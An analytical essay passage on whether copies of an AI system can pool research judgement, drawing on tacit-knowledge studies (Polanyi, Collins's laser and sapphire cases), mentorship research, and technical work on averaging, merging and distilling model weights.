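In the stock model, doubling sample efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of experiments. Sourbut regards raising sample efficiency as the main way to improve judgement when experiments are scarce. Human teams find this hard because it takes very able people and an unusually effective organisation.

AI systems may find it hard as well. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that when AI systems first match people at AI research, they will still learn less from each example, but will make up for it with the huge amount that people have written about current methods. Language models learned about the transformer, the network design they run on, from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, and could not have understood it nearly as well from the original paper. When AI systems invent a method themselves, they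 will have no such material to learn from, so they might fall behind human researchers on new methods even after matching them on old ones.

Forethought calls this effect a "paradigm tax". In the stock model it is a high rate of decay, which the systems cause by moving the frontier. Forethought expects the tax to slow progress but not stop it, since a company could have its models write large amounts of practice material about each new method. It also expects AI research to produce a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. Such an algorithm would probably work across many fields, just as the program AlphaZero used one method to master both chess and Go. The systems would still have to run experiments to find the algorithm, so the limit would apply until they found it.

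An easier way to raise sample efficiency is to keep better records of what each experiment was for. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation in simulation, observes that automated research systems tend to drift. They run many experiments to make small improvements in a target metric, but stop testing the ideas behind those experiments. The proposed remedy includes a card for each experiment that records the prediction alongside the outcome and that the system cannot rewrite afterwards. A pool of copies that drifted could run thousands of experiments and learn little about which kinds are worth running.

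### Thinking longer before each experiment

Copies could also spend far more thought on choosing each experiment, but Sourbut suspects that the returns diminish quickly. In the simplest case, a copy generates many proposals and picks the best. If the value of proposals follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in their number adds less than the one before. The best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

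The copy also has to recognise the best proposal. Suppose its ratings correlate with true value at only 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The proposal it picks from 1,000 will be about one standard deviation better than the average. A researcher whose ratings correlate at 0.6 does almost as well choosing from 10. So weak judgement wastes most of the extra thought. Sourbut notes that real reasoning can do better than this simple case, because a copy can refine and combine its earlier proposals.

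Extra thought would help much more if a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, as one of Forethought's interviewees suspected. If the chance of finding a proposal above a given value falls with the square of that value, generating 100 times as many proposals makes the best one about ten times as valuable. The copy would have to spot that rare proposal, however, and one researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that it could. Experts with decades of experience struggle to do this, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data, which is a poor guide to the exceptions.

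Recent results give some support to each side. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. But they note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Forethought's interviewees had listed removing subtle bugs among the clearest benefits of abundant labour. One of them included cases where a researcher realises only after running an experiment that the question was misguided, which more thought beforehand might have prevented.

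### Learning from past research

Sourbut suggests training copies on research logs and staff interviews, which in the stock model adds to K without waiting for new experiments. But he notes that the copies would compete with the combined experience of everyone in the organisation, which is larger even though much of it is tacit and scattered.

Forethought also observes that examples of good research judgement are much scarcer than examples of coding, and suggests that companies may have to record researchers' screens as they work. Each addition to the stock of judgement also decays like the rest of it. Half is gone in just under three years if judgement decays at 2% a month, or in about seven months in a field where it decays at 10%.

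If the company kept recording its researchers, the copies would receive a steady flow of new observations, and the decay would matter less. This is probably the cheapest way to raise V for the copies, because people would already be paying for the experiments. It would not increase the total number of experiments, so the copies' advantage over the staff would still depend on how much the staff learn from one another.

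### Running smaller experiments

Running smaller experiments is the most direct way around a shortage of computing power. If an experiment one-hundredth the size uses one-hundredth of the computing power, the copies can run 100 of them in place of one large experiment. They learn more overall as long as they learn more than a hundredth as much from each small experiment as they would from the large one. Coding time, rather than computing power, often limits small experiments at present, so extra copies would especially help with them.

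Some methods, however, work only at large scale. A Forethought interviewee gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Copies that tested the method only on small models could have become very confident that it was useless, and pooling would then have spread the mistake to all of them. Forethought adds that some software improvements show their full benefit only with more training compute. It suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, though this figure is not based on a measurement.

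Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. But experiments that use little computing power may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Copies could learn to judge how results change with scale if a company gave them enough pairs of small and large experiments to compare. The large experiments would be expensive, though, and adding copies would not remove that expense.

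Outside computing, experiments are often harder to shrink. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world. Another of Forethought's interviewees said the same of robotics, and thought abundant AI labour would help most by building laboratories that produce results faster. Sourbut is unsure whether AI systems could exceed the best human judgement within a year in most fields, but thinks they might in software and cybersecurity, where a computer can run most of the experiments.

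## The case that judgement passes only through shared practice

Pooling experience across copies of an AI system works only if what one copy learns can reach the others. Some philosophers and sociologists of science have long doubted that research judgement can be taught in writing. They think people learn it by working beside somebody who already has it, as an apprentice learns from a master.

### Knowing more than one can tell

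Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, set out the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). His later book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of someone who knows how to ride a bicycle but can't explain how they keep their balance. The physical rule is that a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into the fall, and for a given lean the curve has to be four times as sharp at half the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

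Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the handle in her palm without attending to it. People can say what they attend to, but they are often "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of what they only rely on. Similarly, a researcher watching an error curve attends to whether the run will fail and relies on small features of the curve that she may never have named.

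In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi argues that an apprentice learns an art by watching the master and imitating him, and so picks up rules that the master himself doesn't know he follows. The apprentice has to trust the master, because he must imitate before he can understand why. If nobody practises an art for a generation, it is lost. Polanyi thought research was such an art. He wrote that universities all over the world taught the contents of science well, but many had not yet acquired the art of doing research.

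Polanyi also applied the idea to choosing what to study. Plato's *Meno* contains a puzzle about how anyone can search for something unknown. If the searcher knows what she is looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if she doesn't, she won't recognise it when she finds it. Polanyi answers in *The Tacit Dimension* that a good scientist senses something hidden before she can say what it is. This ability is very close to research judgement. If he is right, judgement is tacit, and a full set of notes on technique would leave it out.

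Polanyi's examples show that people often can't state what they know. The examples leave open whether someone else could state it for them, as physicists did for cycling, and whether a different kind of learner could use the statement.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge in working laboratories by tracing the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Because a laser either works or doesn't, he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge to build one.

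Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished internal reports, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve links through which the knowledge passed involved someone moving for a longer stay. Visitors often went home, failed, and asked again. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. A copy that summarises other copies' notes without having done the work would be in much the same position as those informants.

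Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an example of what the written accounts left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. A physicist with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, but the connecting wire would be too long and the laser would not work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

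Written accounts could also mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory tried to meet this standard and found it impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

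However, some of this knowledge was missing because people withheld it. The laboratories competed, and one scientist said that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". The early articles mainly served to claim priority. Collins also acknowledges that he chose a favourable case, a new experimental technique that nobody had learned as a student. The lessons about the capacitor and the banister rail were unwritten, but they could easily have been written down, since each would fit in a sentence.

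Other failures were harder to explain. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, found that it didn't work, and gave up. A scientist with a working laser had four contradictory theories of how it operated. Nobody yet understood how the laser worked, so nobody could have explained it in a note.

### Two years of sapphire

In a later case, Collins watched part of the transfer himself. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A crystal's Q measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists wanted a material like that for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Several Western laboratories tried to repeat the measurement,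 but none got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks testing a piece of Russian sapphire, hanging it in 20 different ways, and reached only about 20 million. When they wrote to Checkhov, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned the next summer with another piece and worked with them for 90 hours in a week, and together they measured more than 100 million.

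The table compares the group's earlier practice with Checkhov's. The last column, which is not part of Collins's study, addresses whether a written note could have conveyed the lesson.

| | Glasgow at first | Checkhov | Would a note do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping out the air | about 2½ hours before every run | half as long, with the best vacuum kept for the final run | yes |
| Length of the suspension | long, as in a real detector | as short as possible | yes, if it said why |
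| Material | steel piano wire | fine silk thread | yes |
| Grease | a laboratory grease | a trace of lard, or grease from his own skin | partly, because the right amount is a matter of feel |
| Persistence | accepted a value after a morning of similar results | kept making tiny changes for days | partly |

The Russians had published some of this. Their book mentioned pork fat and included a drawing with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Western physicists had these details but didn't know which ones mattered. Copies of an AI system that read a large shared record could also struggle to tell which details matter.

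The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. Knowing how long to persist with a failing experiment is a large part of research judgement. The group's patience also depended on trust. They hadn't seen a high value in Moscow, but a few days there convinced them that the Russian results were right, and they kept going through months of failure.

Collins suggests that papers should report how hard an experiment was, such as how many runs the first success took and how many a new sample takes now. Readers would then know when it was too early to give up. Copies could easily add these figures to a shared record, because their logs already contain every attempt.

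The study also includes evidence against a strict version of the argument. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire. So personal contact was probably a quicker route to the result rather than the only one.

### Designing nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi draw on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial even in a field with excellent theory and enormous budgets.

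MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the history in more detail. By April 1943, physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well enough for one of them to explain it to the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures. The original plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. It grew partly because of a decision to purify plutonium on site, but also because many tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard. Early work on implosion, which uses explosives to crush the plutonium, suffered from being too mathematical. Researchers reportedly got most of their simple, intuitive understanding from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a British physicist with immense experience of how fluids move.

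By the late 1980s, nuclear weapons designers had put much of their knowledge into computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs still lacked major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield was within 25% of it, and they relied on nuclear tests to correct the programs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that tacit knowledge is "quite literally, embodied in the people who possess it". If nuclear weapons designers died without training successors, later generations could not simply copy the weapons and would have to reinvent them through something like the original process. They conclude that the weapons would then have been uninvented in an important but qualified sense.

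The growth of Los Alamos is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Much of the work was finding out things nobody knew in 1943, such as how reactor plutonium behaves, and a good report could have passed on many of those findings. Designers who wanted nuclear testing to continue also had a reason to stress how little their programs could predict. The intuition that came from Taylor is a better example, because the physicists who lacked it were among the most able in the world and already had the equations.

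The worry about death hardly applies to AI systems, which are immortal in Hinton's sense as long as somebody keeps their weights. If a company also kept the context of a copy that had worked as a weapons designer, it could restart that copy fifty years later in the same state as on its last day of work.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge by the reason nobody has stated it. He calls it relational if people could state it but don't, because they are keeping a secret, don't realise what the listener lacks, or haven't noticed that it matters. Most of the laser and sapphire lessons were relational.

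This should hinder copies much less than people. Copies that work for one company have no grant applications to protect from each other, and a full log records everything a copy did, including actions it didn't realize mattered. Such a log can include nearly every action in software research, but in a sapphire laboratory it would include the grease only if somebody had thought to record it.

One disadvantage of copies with identical weights is that they probably overlook many of the same things, so a thousand of them may not be much better than one at noticing these things. Outsiders, by contrast, often notice what insiders take for granted. The Canadian team's spokesman, for example, realised from past experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant.

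Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. A cyclist can't use the rule about curves because she can't calculate and steer fast enough, but Collins accepts that a machine could. This kind of knowledge makes it hard for AI systems to learn from people who work with their hands. It is a smaller obstacle to learning between copies, since robots of the same design could run the same control program.

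Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Taber (2013), in a review of the book, reports that Collins sees individuals as parasites feeding on this shared knowledge and thinks machines lack it. In research, it would include a field's changing sense of which questions are interesting and how much evidence is enough. Taber also includes craft knowledge that passes between laboratories only when people move between them. The sapphire study doesn't fit that classification well, because Collins found that both groups already shared the broad language of science and that the knowledge that passed between them was of other kinds.

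Language models are an awkward case for this part of Collins's argument. In 2001, he gave speaking one's native language in acceptable phrases as an example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to do it from text, by imitating an enormous number of examples without anyone writing out the rules for them. Collins may therefore have been right that explicit instruction isn't enough, but wrong that the learner has to live among the people it learns from.

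Research judgement may be harder to learn from text than language is, because text contains far more examples of finished sentences than of scientists deciding what to drop. Researchers' sense of what matters in their field also keeps changing after a model's training ends. Copies of the model could follow these changes by reading new papers, though many of them appear first in conversation. If thousands of copies mostly worked with each other, they might develop their own standards, and nobody knows whether those would be better or worse than human ones.

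### When experts' intuitions deserve trust

So far the argument has assumed that experienced researchers have good judgement to pass on. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to establish when this is true of experts in general. Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires two things:

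1. a regular environment, in which the signs an expert can observe are reliably connected to what happens next;
2. enough chance to learn those connections, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Firefighters meet both conditions fairly well. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning, and the commander soon learns whether he was right. People who predict individual share prices do not meet both, because any reliable sign would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein add that a person's confidence is a poor guide, because experts can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions are met.

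Small decisions in a research project often meet the conditions. A researcher who suspects a learning rate is too high can test this within hours, and the same signs recur from one run to the next. Choosing whole projects meets the conditions much less well, because results take years and depend partly on luck. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that lists physicists and mathematicians among the professionals with real expertise, but they also say most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. In an early study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experts on statistical methods, including two textbook authors, chose unsuitable sample sizes when they followed their intuition.

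A researcher known for choosing good projects may therefore have been partly lucky, and her apprentices may learn her confidence along with her skill. Feedback can even be misleading, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. A research director can make a similar mistake if she gives the best staff and the most computing power to the projects she believes in, then takes their success as proof that she chose well.

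Pooling could matter a great deal where the signs of success are weak, because it provides more cases. Suppose an early sign raises a project's chance of success from 10% to 12%. Telling this effect apart from luck takes roughly 3,800 projects with the sign and as many without it. Nobody could learn it from the 20 or so projects of one career, and no master could teach it, but AI copies that pooled their experience of 30,000 projects could find it.

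Good evidence shows that statistics can beat intuition in such conditions. Kahneman and Klein report an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgement with statistical prediction. The statistical method did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the rest showed no difference. But the method requires a reliable measure of success, many similar cases, and stable conditions. Frontier research often lacks all of these, so shared practice may still be the best source of judgement there, even if not a very good one.

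### What students and colleagues lose

If judgement passes through people, losing a good scientist should harm those who worked with her. Economists have studied this by looking at deaths and dismissals, which remove scientists for reasons largely unrelated to how promising their colleagues are.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 leading life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The losses depended more on how close the coauthors were to the scientist in topic than on how close they were physically, which would be surprising if people learned mainly by working side by side. However, coauthors keep the judgement they have already acquired when a scientist dies, so the fall probably reflects the loss of new ideas and advice, and perhaps of help with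 funding.

A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, followed the fields of 452 such scientists. After the deaths, collaborators published less in those fields, while other researchers published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A leading scientist's circle may therefore pass on her judgement so well that other good ideas stay out. A pool of copies that all had the same judgement could keep such ideas out of a whole field.

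Students seem to depend more on the people around them than established scientists do. Fabian Waldinger studied the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, which removed many professors from some German departments and none from others. In *Quality Matters* (2010), he compared doctoral students in mathematics across these departments. When the quality of the professors was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that losing colleagues had no measurable effect on the productivity of the established physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed.

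The two results fit Polanyi's account quite well, because apprentices lost something that experienced scientists apparently no longer needed. The dismissals also make it unlikely that the students' results merely reflect better students choosing better professors. But a good professor gives a student much more than judgement, including a promising topic, technical training and introductions to editors, and the figures combine the effects of all of these.

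Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, come closer to separating judgement from the rest. Using records of nearly 40,000 scientists, they compared students whose mentors later won prizes with similar students whose mentors had comparable records at the time. The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves or reach comparable distinction. Since the mentors had not yet won, the prize's prestige can't have helped the students during their training. The most successful students also worked on their own topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor.

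If the mentors had mainly passed on topics or techniques, students who stayed close to their mentor's work should have done best. The result suggests the students learned something more general, such as how to recognise a good problem. It could also mean that students with unusually good judgement picked the best mentors before anyone else noticed them. Matching on past records can't rule this out.

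### A line of saxophone students

The most direct application of this argument to AI is in Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). He imagines teaching the saxophone to a line of people who have never played. The first student tries for one session and writes notes for the second, who reads them, tries, and writes notes for the third. He argues that even if the line were infinite, no notes would let the next student play well on the first try, and that at some point the experience has to accumulate in a single brain. He expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work, and says these systems can't do whole jobs as well as people while they only pass text files from one session to the next.

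The saxophone is a favourable example for Patel because playing it is largely a physical skill. The student's lips and fingers have to change, and reading doesn't change them. Chess avoids this problem because the player's hands hardly matter. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. If a copy had to hold them all as notes in a context of one to two million tokens, it would have between 10 and 40 tokens for each. That is about enough to write down a position, but leaves little room to explain what to do about it. A copy could look patterns up as it needed them, but most of the skill is noticing which one to look for. So Patel's argument probably holds for some purely mental skills as well.

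How far this argument holds for research judgement depends on how much of that judgement people could write down if they tried. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it. At first, the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers asked them in detail about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training course that spread widely.

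Before the interviews, this knowledge would have looked like a perfect example of knowledge that passes only through shared practice, but it was tacit because nobody had taken the trouble to extract it. New nurses who took the course could at least start with the right signs to look for, though its wide use doesn't prove that they became as good as the experienced ones. Interviewing experts in this way takes time, which is one reason people seldom do it. Copies could question each other about every decision with little effort, though a copy's account of its reasons may be no more reliable than a nurse's.

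Copies can also pass on experience without putting it into words. If a copy has practised something for a whole session, the company can start another with the same weights and context, and the new copy will be in the same state as the first. Training a model on the logs of a skilled copy is close to Polanyi's apprenticeship, since the model imitates even habits that the copy never described.

Patel thinks the solution is to let experience change the weights, so his argument is against relying on notes, not against pooling. Duplicating a copy is enough when that copy has all the relevant experience, but it doesn't combine what two copies have learned separately. Duplicating a saxophonist and a pianist, for example, wouldn't produce someone who plays both instruments. Patel says that pooling many separately updated sets of weights into one model may be technically harder than updating a single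 set, but he expects developers to solve this eventually.

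## Whether what copies learn can be merged into one set of weights

Developers already use the kind of averaging Hinton describes every time they train a large model. Each machine computes a weight change from its own share of the data, and all of them then apply the average:

Δθ = (1/N) Σ Δθᵢ

N is the number of machines and Δθᵢ is the change that machine i computes. Because all the machines start from the same weights, the average equals the change a single machine would have computed from all the data. The machines then hold identical weights again before the next step, which usually begins within seconds.

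Merging is harder when copies learn separately for weeks, because each would adjust its own weights thousands of times before anyone averaged them. After the first adjustment, the copies have slightly different weights, so a change that helps one may not help another. Averaging their weights no longer gives the result that a single learner would have reached from all their experience.

### Two right answers with a wrong average

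Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and outputs their product, which should be 1. One copy learns a = b = 1 and another learns a = b = −1. Both are right, but averaging their weights gives a = b = 0, so the merged model outputs 0.

A common start makes this much less likely. Training moves a copy from a = b = 0.5 towards a = b = 1, so two copies starting there should end up on the same side. They could still reach different right answers. If one learns a = 2 and b = 0.5 while the other learns the reverse, both weights average 1.25, and the merged copy outputs 1.56 instead of 1. If the copies have only drifted to 1.1 and 0.909, the merged copy outputs 1.009. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the copies, so frequent averaging keeps it very small.

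Real networks have very many equivalent arrangements like these. For example, swapping two units and all their connections changes many weights but leaves the output the same. Hinton's bandwidth argument assumes that each weight does the same job in every copy. That is exactly true at the start but becomes less reliable as the copies learn separately. The toy model can't show how quickly this happens in a network with billions of weights, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

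### Averaging less often

Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo in 2023 to reduce traffic between data centres by letting groups of machines train separately for longer. Each group, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps on its own data. A central program then averages the learners' weight changes, adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, and sends the new weights back to every learner. The experiments also show how far copies can drift apart before averaging does harm.

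The best recent result comes from Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight learners that exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps. The model's mean score on seven text benchmarks was 69.8, against 70.1 for a model whose machines averaged their updates at every step. Scores held up when simulated hardware failures repeatedly removed learners, which later rejoined with outdated weights. In shorter runs, the method also matched standard training for models of up to 9 billion parameters.

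Results tend to get worse with more learners and longer gaps between averaging. *LACCO* (2026) reports tests of DiLoCo on a model with 134 million parameters, with averaging every 30 steps. Going from two learners to 16, with the same total amount of data per step, raised the prediction error from 2.941 to 3.143, which made the model about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 23 equally likely tokens instead of 19. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), the equivalent number of tokens for two learners was 34.1 with averaging at every step, 35.4 with averaging every 128 steps and 36.4 with averaging every 512. With four learners, however, averaging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than averaging every step.

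The harm from merging may also appear only later in training. Acker, Becker and colleagues trained a small chat model of about 550 million parameters with eight learners that averaged their weight changes every 100 steps (*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, 2025). Initial training looked stable, but after further training on dialogue the model scored 0.016 on a combined measure of chat tasks, compared with 0.119 for the standard version. Switching to ordinary training for the later stages did not fix this. Acker and colleagues suspect that the learners' internal representations had drifted apart.

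That result is probably only a weak warning. The DiLoCo model already had a clearly higher error before the dialogue training, so the settings may not have suited it. The standard model also did poorly, scoring 33% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. Douillard and colleagues report that their own method did not hinder later training.

None of these experiments comes close to weeks of separate research. Even 512 steps usually take minutes or hours, and the learners all read similar text. A copy that works on protein chemistry for three weeks would drift for much longer than these learners, and in a different direction from a copy working on compilers.

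Researchers in federated learning have studied the problem of different data for longer. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced its basic method, federated averaging, in 2017. A central server sends a model to many phones or hospitals, each trains it on data that never leave the premises, and the server averages the returned weights:

θ = Σ (nᵢ/n) θᵢ

Here nᵢ is the amount of data participant i has, and n is the total. One phone's owner may write in Korean and another in medical abbreviations, so training on their data moves the weights in different directions, and the average may not work very well for either owner.

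The largest recent run of a similar kind is *Covenant-72B* (2026). Anyone could join over the internet, and the participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters that was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in data centres. Earlier runs over the internet reached 10 and 40 billion parameters and admitted only approved participants. So many machines with separate owners can train one model together. But the run was ordinary pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text, so it doesn't show that the participants could have pooled private experience of different kinds of work.

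### Merging copies that have specialised

With model merging, a developer doesn't combine anything until the separate training is over. She trains several copies of one model for different skills and then combines their weights by arithmetic. A simple average is one option. Another, called Task Arithmetic, adds up all the changes and multiplies the sum by a chosen number λ:

θ = θ₀ + λ Σ (θᵢ − θ₀)

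A refinement called TIES drops the smallest changes and settles disagreements about whether a weight should go up or down.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested these methods on copies that had drifted unusually far. They trained six specialists from one model with 35 billion parameters, each with large-scale training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning (training on tasks with graded results). They then tried to combine all six sets of skills in one model of the same size. The table shows some of their results, with the distillation methods explained below.

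| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain | General reasoning | Business tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% | 75.26 | 72.90 |
| Six specialists, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% | 79.22 | 74.56 |
| Simple average | 70.96 | 24.1% | 74.40 | 71.94 |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% | 75.15 | 72.20 |
| Plain distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% | 75.87 | 69.26 |
| Liang and colleagues' distillation | 73.57 | 97.0% | 78.90 | 74.30 |

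Averaging kept 74% of the gain in understanding business questions, but it made the model worse than the starting model at general reasoning and at long tasks with tools. To find out why, Liang and colleagues gradually moved the starting model's weights towards each specialist's. Business understanding improved early, but reasoning and tool use improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist's. Research judgement is probably more like reasoning and long tasks than like business knowledge, so averaging might lose most of it. All the percentages concern a total gain of only 3.6 points, so small differences in score change them a lot.

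Other tests of merging have gone better and worse. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging five specialists in text and images closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and the specialists, while a similar experiment with text specialists closed less than half. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared six merging methods on four models, using twelve specialised versions of each that different people had trained for overlapping or conflicting purposes. Only Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably gave an improvement. Copies of one company's model would be easier to merge than these versions, since the company would control how each copy trained.

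*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes a "see-saw effect" in which merging improves one skill and damages another. The model's developers therefore used distillation to combine five specialist models.

### Teaching one model what several have learned

Distillation avoids the problem of the two right answers because the student learns from what the specialists do and never has to match their weights. A copy with a = b = −1 outputs 1, and a student can learn to output 1 with whatever weights it has. The version that most developers now use works in three steps:

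1. The student receives a question from one specialist's field and writes its own answer.
2. At each token of that answer, the specialist supplies the probability it would give to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

The student writes the answers itself so that it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. It would rarely see those situations if it only studied specialists' finished answers. When Liang and colleagues trained their student on the specialists' correct answers instead, it recovered only 10.7% of the gain.

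The plain method, in which the student writes its own answers, still recovered only 30.0% of the gain. Liang and colleagues started the student from the average of all the weights, which brought its choices of words closer to every specialist's. They chose questions that a specialist could answer and the starting model could not, and gave every specialist equal influence. They also used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher, to stop the student from drifting too far. With these changes, the student recovered 97.0% of the gain, compared with 79.8% for the strongest earlier method, and slightly beat the specialist in visual perception. On a smaller public model with five specialists, the figure was 97.5%.

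The whole process took 585 chip-hours on H100s, which would be about 18 hours on the 32 chips used. A company could therefore combine a few specialists of this size every day.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of distillation with twelve specialists and a model of 250 billion parameters. Each question goes to only one specialist, so adding specialists doesn't increase the computation needed to run them as teachers, but it does increase the storage needed. At two bytes per weight, a model of this size takes up 500 gigabytes, so a thousand separately trained copies would need 500 terabytes. The developers say they aimed to match the specialists, and that they deliberately gave up the chance to surpass them when they left out any reward for better answers.

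These are the best results so far for merging what copies learn, and they show that copies can change a great deal and still contribute to one model. But the specialists learned from prepared collections of questions, usually with a way to grade the answers. A copy that has spent three weeks on research may have made only a few dozen important decisions, and nobody may yet know which were right.

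The developers also knew which specialist to trust on each question. Suppose two copies have worked on similar projects and disagree about which of two experiments is worth running. To use the method, somebody has to choose which copy will be the teacher, and that takes the judgement the merged model is supposed to acquire. If both copies teach the merged model, it will probably learn to be undecided, which might be reasonable but isn't better judgement than either copy had.

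### Learning without forgetting

What a copy learns can be merged only if the copy retains it. Catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning, happens because a network stores many lessons in the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both zero at first. It has to learn lesson A, that w₁ + w₂ should equal 1, and lesson B, that w₁ should equal 0. Training on A alone raises both weights to 0.5. Training on B alone then lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the sum falls to 0.5 and the model has half forgotten A. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 satisfy both lessons, and training would reach them if it kept alternating between A and B.

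Mixing in old material works for the same reason. Another common remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for larger changes of skill. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

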